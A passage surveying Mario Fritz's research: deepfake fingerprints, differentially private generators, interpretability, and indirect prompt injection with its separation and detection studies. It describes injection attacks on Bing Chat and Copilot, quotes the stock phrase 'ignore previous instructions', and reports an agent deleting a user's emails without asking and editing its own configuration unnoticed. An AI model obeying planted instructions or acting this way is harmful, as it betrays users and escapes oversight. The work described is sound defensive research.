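In two later papers, Yu, Fritz and their co-authors added fingerprints deliberately instead of relying on accidental traces. The first (2021) hides a fingerprint in the training pictures, and the generator then reproduces it in its output. The second (2022) lets a developer give each released copy of a generator its own fingerprint, so that the developer can trace a fake to whoever received that copy. Deliberate fingerprints are much more dependable than accidental traces, but they only work if the developer cooperates, and a forger can use a generator that has none.

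If a picture is unmarked, a detector has to judge whether it is fake. Detectors often do very well on fakes like those in their training data and badly on fakes made by a newer method. This is the same difficulty as with the shop photographs and the webcam in 2010. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2026), by Andrii Yermakov, Jan Čech, Jiri Matas and Fritz, addresses it by adjusting only a tiny part of a large pre-trained vision model, which leaves less room for learning the quirks of one set of fakes. Good results on existing test collections are encouraging, but they can't show how well the detector will do on fakes from future generators.

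### Artificial patients

Fritz's medical projects use similar generators to make artificial health records, and membership inference works on generators as well. Differential privacy, the standard protection, has an exact definition. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

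The smaller ε is, the less any one person can affect the result; δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Unlike *RelaxLoss*, differential privacy protects against every attack, including those not yet invented. If δ is negligible and an attacker starts with even odds, no method of guessing whether someone was in the data can be right more often than e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is about 73 per cent for ε = 1.

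The usual way to train a network under differential privacy is to limit the size of each training step and add random noise to it. The noise makes the network worse, and GANs are already hard to train. *GS-WGAN* (2020), by Dingfan Chen, Tribhuvanesh Orekondy and Fritz, reduces the damage by training the discriminator normally and adding noise only to the signals it sends back to the generator. This protects the data because the generator learns only from those signals, and the discriminator, which is trained on real data, doesn't have to be released. Chen, Orekondy and Fritz also chose a type of GAN that naturally keeps the signals close to a known size, so limiting them loses little information. Researchers can then use the generator to make as many artificial records as they want without weakening the privacy guarantee.

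The experiments used small pictures of digits and clothes, which are very different from patient records. Researchers who train private image generators also often accept an ε of around 10, at which the bound on an attacker's success is above 99.99 per cent. The formal guarantee then provides very little protection, although real attacks are usually much less successful than the bound allows.

In 2024, Chen, Marie Oestreich and colleagues, including Fritz, tested five privacy-preserving methods for generating artificial gene-activity data from real data. Most did reasonably well on the usual measures, such as whether a classifier trained on the artificial data works on real data, but none reproduced the biology accurately. This is probably the most important result in this line of work, because a biologist who used such data to look for relationships between genes could find ones that don't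 exist and miss ones that do.

*Towards Useful and Private Synthetic Omics* (2026) continues the comparison with a larger group of 22 authors, including Fritz, Oliver Stegle and Antti Honkela. It is a community benchmark of generators for omics data, which here means measurements of the activity of very many genes at once. A shared test is a sensible response to the 2024 result, since developers had been choosing measures that made their own methods look good.

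### Looking inside the models

Fritz continued to work on vision after moving into security, and he still publishes with Schiele. With Moritz Böhle, they developed B-cos networks (2022), image classifiers that are easier to interpret. For any picture, the network's whole calculation reduces to a single set of weights on the pixels, which can be displayed to show how much each part of the picture counted towards the answer. Most explanation methods have to approximate these contributions after training.

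An explanation is of limited use if it changes after a trivial change to the picture. In 2025 Alaa Anani, Tobias Lorenz, Fritz and Schiele published a way to certify explanations pixel by pixel. It runs the explanation method on many noisy copies of a picture and keeps a pixel's result only if it is largely the same across the copies. Statistics then guarantee that no change to the picture below a certain size can alter the results it keeps. The method requires extra computation and leaves some pixels without a result.

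*Certified Circuits* (2026), by the same four and Jonas Fischer, brings guarantees of stability to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the steps by which a network reaches its answers. A "circuit" is a small part of a network that accounts for a particular ability, such as recognising dogs. Researchers find it by testing which components matter on a set of example inputs. A slightly different set may produce a different circuit, which makes it unclear whether they have learned about the network or only about their examples.

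## What has he found and argued about language models and AI risk?

In February 2023, Kai Greshake and Christoph Endres of sequire technology, an IT company in Saarbrücken, brought CISPA the hypothesis that an attacker could take control of an application built on an LLM by planting text for the model to read. Koltermann (2023) reports in *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered through successful cooperation* that CISPA researchers confirmed this in experiments and that the group wrote up its first findings within a week.

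The original idea was therefore not Fritz's. The full paper, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), named the attack indirect prompt injection. Greshake and Sahar Abdelnabi, then at CISPA, contributed equally. The other authors were Shailesh Mishra of Saarland University, and Thorsten Holz and Fritz of CISPA. Koltermann does not say what each of these three did. Fritz is the last author, a place that usually goes to a senior researcher who supervised the work.

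### When data act as instructions

An email assistant built on an LLM puts the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of the emails into one input. The model has learned to follow instructions anywhere in that input, and nothing reliably marks the emails as data. If an email contains a request to forward the user's contacts, the model may carry it out as if the user had asked. Databases had a similar weakness in the 1990s, and programmers learned to keep commands and data apart. This is harder with an LLM because commands and data are both written in ordinary language.

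In most earlier attacks on chatbots, the attacker was the person typing, whereas an indirect injection makes that person the victim and doesn't require the attacker to have access to the application. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated six kinds of harm using Microsoft's Bing Chat, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and mock applications they had built on OpenAI's models.

| Harm | What the researchers demonstrated | Where |
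|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The chatbot coaxes users into revealing their real names and passes them on | Bing Chat, mock application |
| Fraud | The chatbot promotes a fake prize to obtain login details | Bing Chat |
| Malware | The chatbot recommends harmful links; an injected email spreads itself to the user's contacts | Bing Chat (links), mock application (email) |
| Intrusion | The attacker sends new commands remotely, or the injection survives in the application's memory; code suggestions change | Mock application, Copilot (code) |
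| Manipulated content | The chatbot gives false summaries or hides a news source | Bing Chat |
| Loss of service | The chatbot stalls or corrupts its own searches | Bing Chat |

Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known manipulative prompt, but it accepted such text from a web page. The attacks also needed little skill, because the researchers often had to state only a goal, such as persuading the user without raising suspicion, and the model generated the persuasion techniques.

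They reported no success rates, so the paper shows that these attacks were possible but not how reliably they worked. The Copilot attack was much less effective in larger programs. The researchers tested Bing Chat with web pages stored on their own computers to avoid exposing other people to the attacks.

They informed OpenAI and Microsoft, but according to Koltermann, the companies could not fully fix the problem. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security took up the findings and advised companies to have a person approve any critical action by an AI system. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Compromising LLMs*, called the paper "the most thorough review of prompt injection attacks I've seen yet".

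### How common injections are now

By 2026 injections had spread to ordinary websites. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang documented this in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study partly from CISPA but without Fritz. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known phrasings such as "ignore previous instructions" and, after checking the matches, found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The true number is probably higher, because the search could not find unfamiliar wording.

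Website operators had placed about 80 per cent of these injections on their own sites, often to keep AI systems from using their content or to detect automated visitors, so many are not attacks on users. Others were meant to improve somebody's reputation. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest rate at which models followed the injected instructions was 8 per cent, for smaller models reading plain text. The rate fell to about 1 per cent or less when the input kept the page's structure.

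These rates are low, but most of the injections were crude and relied on a few stock phrases. A determined attacker would write a better one and send it to a chosen victim, whose assistant might have access to email and files. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at Microsoft, still describes indirect prompt injection as widely considered the foremost security threat to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools.

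### Can a model keep instructions and data apart?

Abdelnabi later moved to Microsoft and then to Tübingen, but she and Fritz have kept working together. CISPA lists at least ten joint papers from 2024 and 2025. One of them, on how LLMs choose among possible answers, won a best paper award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Two others continue the work on prompt injection.

For the first, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, set out to define the missing separation precisely enough to measure it. Egor Zverev and the last author, Christoph Lampert, are at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. They treat a model g as having one slot for instructions and one for data. The separation score is

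sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here s is the task, d is the data, and x is a short extra instruction called a "probe". D measures how much the model's output changes when the probe moves from the data slot to the instruction slot, and E is the average over many examples. A model that joins the two slots receives the same text either way, so its score is zero. The score is high if a model follows the probe only when it is in the instruction slot.

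Nobody can calculate this directly, because a model has far too many possible outputs. The researchers therefore wrote probes, each with a one-word answer that is unlikely to appear otherwise. In one example, the model has to judge whether a text about a failed product is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has followed the probe. The practical score is based only on cases in which the word appears when the probe is in the instruction slot. It is the share of those cases in which the word does not appear when the probe is in the data slot.

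They tested nine models on 9,160 such examples. Each cell below gives the separation score, followed by "utility", the percentage of probes that the model answered when it was supposed to. Fine-tuning means further training, here to ignore instructions in the data.

| Model | Unmodified | Best warning in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 / 83.3 | 95.3 / 96.6 | not tested |
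| GPT-3.5 | 56.6 / 79.2 | 89.5 / 83.2 | not tested |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 / 86.0 | 49.8 / 74.0 | 98.4 / 51.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 / 84.8 | 30.8 / 86.2 | 97.0 / 69.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 / 36.7 | 92.4 / 15.3 | 95.0 / 30.1 |

The weakest models often scored best on separation. Gemma-2B probably ignored probes in the data because it struggled to do two tasks at once, and that weakness would not protect it from an attacker. Fine-tuning nearly solved the separation problem but made most models less useful. GPT-4 scored well on both separation and usefulness once the prompt told it to ignore instructions in the data, though it had helped to generate the test, which may have given it an advantage. It still followed hundreds of probes in the data.

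These models are now old, and a score on harmless probes is weak evidence of how a model would withstand an attacker who can keep trying new wording. The definition has lasted better than the scores. Zverev and colleagues suspected that a real solution would require changing the models' design. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) proposed such a change in *ASIDE*, a paper Fritz did not co-write. Their model represents the same word by different numbers depending on whether it belongs to the instructions or the data.

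### Detecting a hijacked model from the inside

The other follow-up, *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024), assumes that models will confuse the two and aims to detect when they do. It uses a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes text. Fritz was one of six authors, and the other five were at Microsoft.

Their detector first gives the model only the user's task, with a request to list the instructions it is about to carry out, and records the activations at the last word. It then adds the email or web page and records the activations again. The difference between the two is called the "activation delta". A simple classifier, trained on deltas from clean texts and from texts with an inserted instruction, uses the delta to predict whether the model has drifted from the user's task.

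The researchers built a dataset of more than 500,000 examples, mostly by inserting instructions into paragraphs from question-answering collections. They trained the classifier on harmless insertions and tested it on malicious ones. On all six models, the best version had a ROC AUC of at least 0.99. ROC AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random poisoned text as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

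To test whether the classifier was only detecting a change of subject, Abdelnabi and colleagues compared texts that contained the same question, either as an instruction to the model or as a natural part of the passage ("you may be wondering..."). Classifiers using the early layers did little better than guessing, but those using later layers still scored about 0.99. The classifier evidently responds to whether the model treats a sentence as an instruction.

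The score fell to 0.934 on a harder private collection of about 13,000 examples, with long documents, several languages and subtler injections. Retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989. Even a score this high can mean many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one web page in 124,000 contains an injection and the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean pages, it will raise about 1,240 false alarms for each real injection. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that build on someone else's model don't have.

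A more basic objection to both follow-ups is that they treat any instruction in the data as something the model should not follow, while people increasingly ask agents to do what a document says. In their 2026 paper, Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that tells the reader to send a completed report to an address. That instruction is only content if the user wants a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to follow the document. Strict separation is still sensible for an assistant that only summarises, but a defence for agents also has to work out how much authority the user meant to give a document. Three of Fritz's co-authors on the detector, Giovanni Cherubin, Ahmed Salem and Andrew Paverd, also worked on the paper by Chang and colleagues.

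### What Fritz says for himself

Fritz has made most of his arguments about AI risk in papers with several authors. His clearest individual statements are brief quotations in press releases. In *Successful year for ELSA network* (Theobald, 2024), he says that LLMs "still have enormous weaknesses" and that investment in AI safety should at least match investment in AI development, and perhaps greatly exceed it. He gives no reason there for that ratio. In 2023 he told Koltermann that Europe had to catch up with the leaders in AI and should use its approach to trustworthy AI as a competitive advantage.

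The titles of Fritz's talks suggest that he sees AI risk largely from a security researcher's point of view. He lists a 2023 keynote giving "a cybersecurity perspective" on LLMs and a panel on AI and cybersecurity at the EU AI Alliance Assembly. According to its title, his 2024 contribution to a European AI Office workshop was about which lessons from cybersecurity have and have not been learnt in deploying general-purpose AI. He could also reach policymakers through ELSA.

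In the 2023 paper, he and his co-authors contrasted their attacks, which were already practical, with "futuristic risks" such as AI systems that seek power, though they thought those risks were still worth evaluating. He has given such risks more attention in more recent joint papers.

### Should safety come before open-ended agents?

In 2026 Fritz was the last author of two position papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Position papers argue for a view instead of mainly reporting a result. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) is about AI systems that keep producing new things without a fixed goal, such as an agent that chooses its own research questions. Abdelnabi and Ruta Binkyte are also co-authors.

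They adopt a definition with two conditions. Let Mₜ be what an observer has learned by time t, let A be something the system produces later, and let L be the observer's error in predicting it. For times t < t′ < t*, the conditions are:

- Novelty: E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ′)] < E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ*)] for some later t*. If the observer stops learning at time t, there will always be something later that is harder to predict.
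- Learnability: E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ*)] > E[L(Mₜ′, Aₜ*)]. An observer who has watched for longer predicts better.

Because these systems keep producing new kinds of output, a safety test covers only what they produce at the time. Sheth and colleagues conclude that developers have to monitor the systems continually, limit how far and fast the systems explore, and update the safeguards as the systems change. They also want governments to require audits of the most capable systems. They argue that speed, novelty and safety conflict, so developers should state openly which of these they are giving up.

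A system that meets the definition is unpredictable but not necessarily dangerous. A program that writes endlessly surprising melodies, for example, satisfies both conditions and threatens nobody. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that their claim about alignment (whether a system's behaviour fits human values) does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. The argument is strongest for systems that can act in the world.

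Their real-world examples involve OpenClaw, an AI agent already in wide use. In one case, it began deleting a user's emails after the instruction to ask first had dropped out of its working memory. In another, it added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Both cases are good reasons to worry about agents in general, but the first is weak evidence about open-ended systems in particular, because an agent that tidies an inbox has a fixed task.

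The most serious objection Sheth and colleagues discuss is that open-ended systems may be impossible to constrain without destroying what makes them useful. Excessive caution could then delay valuable science and still not make the systems safe. They reply that they want early analysis of the risks, not broad limits on development, and that such analysis would help prevent both accidents and hasty regulation. This addresses the worry about delay better than the one about feasibility. If nobody can make such a system safe enough, "safety must precede deployment" means not deploying it, and they avoid saying so.

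### Can causality reconcile the goals of trustworthy AI?

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) addresses the conflicts between fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and accuracy. It describes the first four as requirements that something stay the same. Fairness requires that predictions not change with a protected attribute such as age, and privacy requires that removing one person's data make almost no difference. Robustness requires a model to work equally well in a new hospital, and explainability requires it to respond to relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones. Training for accuracy works against these requirements because it rewards a model for using any correlation that improves its predictions.

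They propose drawing a graph of what causes what, then blocking only the unacceptable paths. They illustrate this with simulated patients and a model that predicts who will return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects both laboratory results, which are a legitimate reason for a different prediction, and type of insurance, which is not. A standard fairness method weakens both paths and reduces accuracy. Adding noise to all the data also reduces accuracy, and an attacker can still infer the insurance type from other information. The model that uses the graph does best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with only partial causal knowledge does best in a hospital that was not in the training data.

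The graph-based model was almost guaranteed to succeed. The simulation measures fairness by how little predictions depend on insurance, and privacy by how hard insurance is to infer, so a model that drops insurance based on the graph will naturally do well on both. Binkyte and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept and say they chose it to show the conflict clearly.

The main objection to the proposal is that people rarely know the correct graph in practice, and a wrong one can block legitimate paths or leave harmful ones open. Binkyte and colleagues answer that partial knowledge and training data from varied settings can still help, as in the simulation, but concede that such methods can fail when the settings are too few or too similar. Some conflicts remain even with a perfect graph, since strong privacy often reduces usefulness and people disagree about which causes are fair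 to use. Binkyte and colleagues make a good case that causal reasoning clarifies these conflicts, but not that it is "the solution", as their title calls it.

### Estimating risks and deciding on release

Another group of papers is about how much effort a risk deserves. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), a three-page article in *Science*, has 22 authors. All but the first two are listed alphabetically, so Fritz's position doesn't show how much he contributed. Proportionality is a principle of EU law under which a measure must suit its purpose and impose no greater burden than necessary. Applied to AI, it favours demanding tests for models that could do great harm and lighter ones for the rest. But regulators need some idea of the risk before they can decide how thoroughly to test for it.

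Fritz and 19 co-authors wrote *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), with Steve Barrett as first author. Risk models of this type generally divide harm into parts, such as the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage per attack, and estimate how AI changes each part. This makes assumptions visible, so critics can challenge a particular number instead of a general impression. But there is little data on attacks that AI has only recently made possible, and errors in several estimates can multiply into a very large error in the total.

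When data are lacking, analysts often use the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This is slow and expensive. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), Tobias Lorenz and Fritz propose using LLMs to make these estimates. LLMs can produce hundreds of them much faster than a human panel can. But LLMs have learned from much the same text and may share the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. Checking their estimates against known outcomes would help, but few outcomes are known for the newest risks.

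A developer that has estimated the risks still has to decide whether to release the model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which CISPA lists among Fritz's papers for a conference on game theory and security, offers a framework for treating responsible release as a game. In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. AI releases fit this description because a new model may help both attackers and defenders, and a developer that waits may see a competitor release first. The recommendations of any such framework depend on the value it assigns to each outcome, and a company and the people its model might harm are unlikely to agree on those values.
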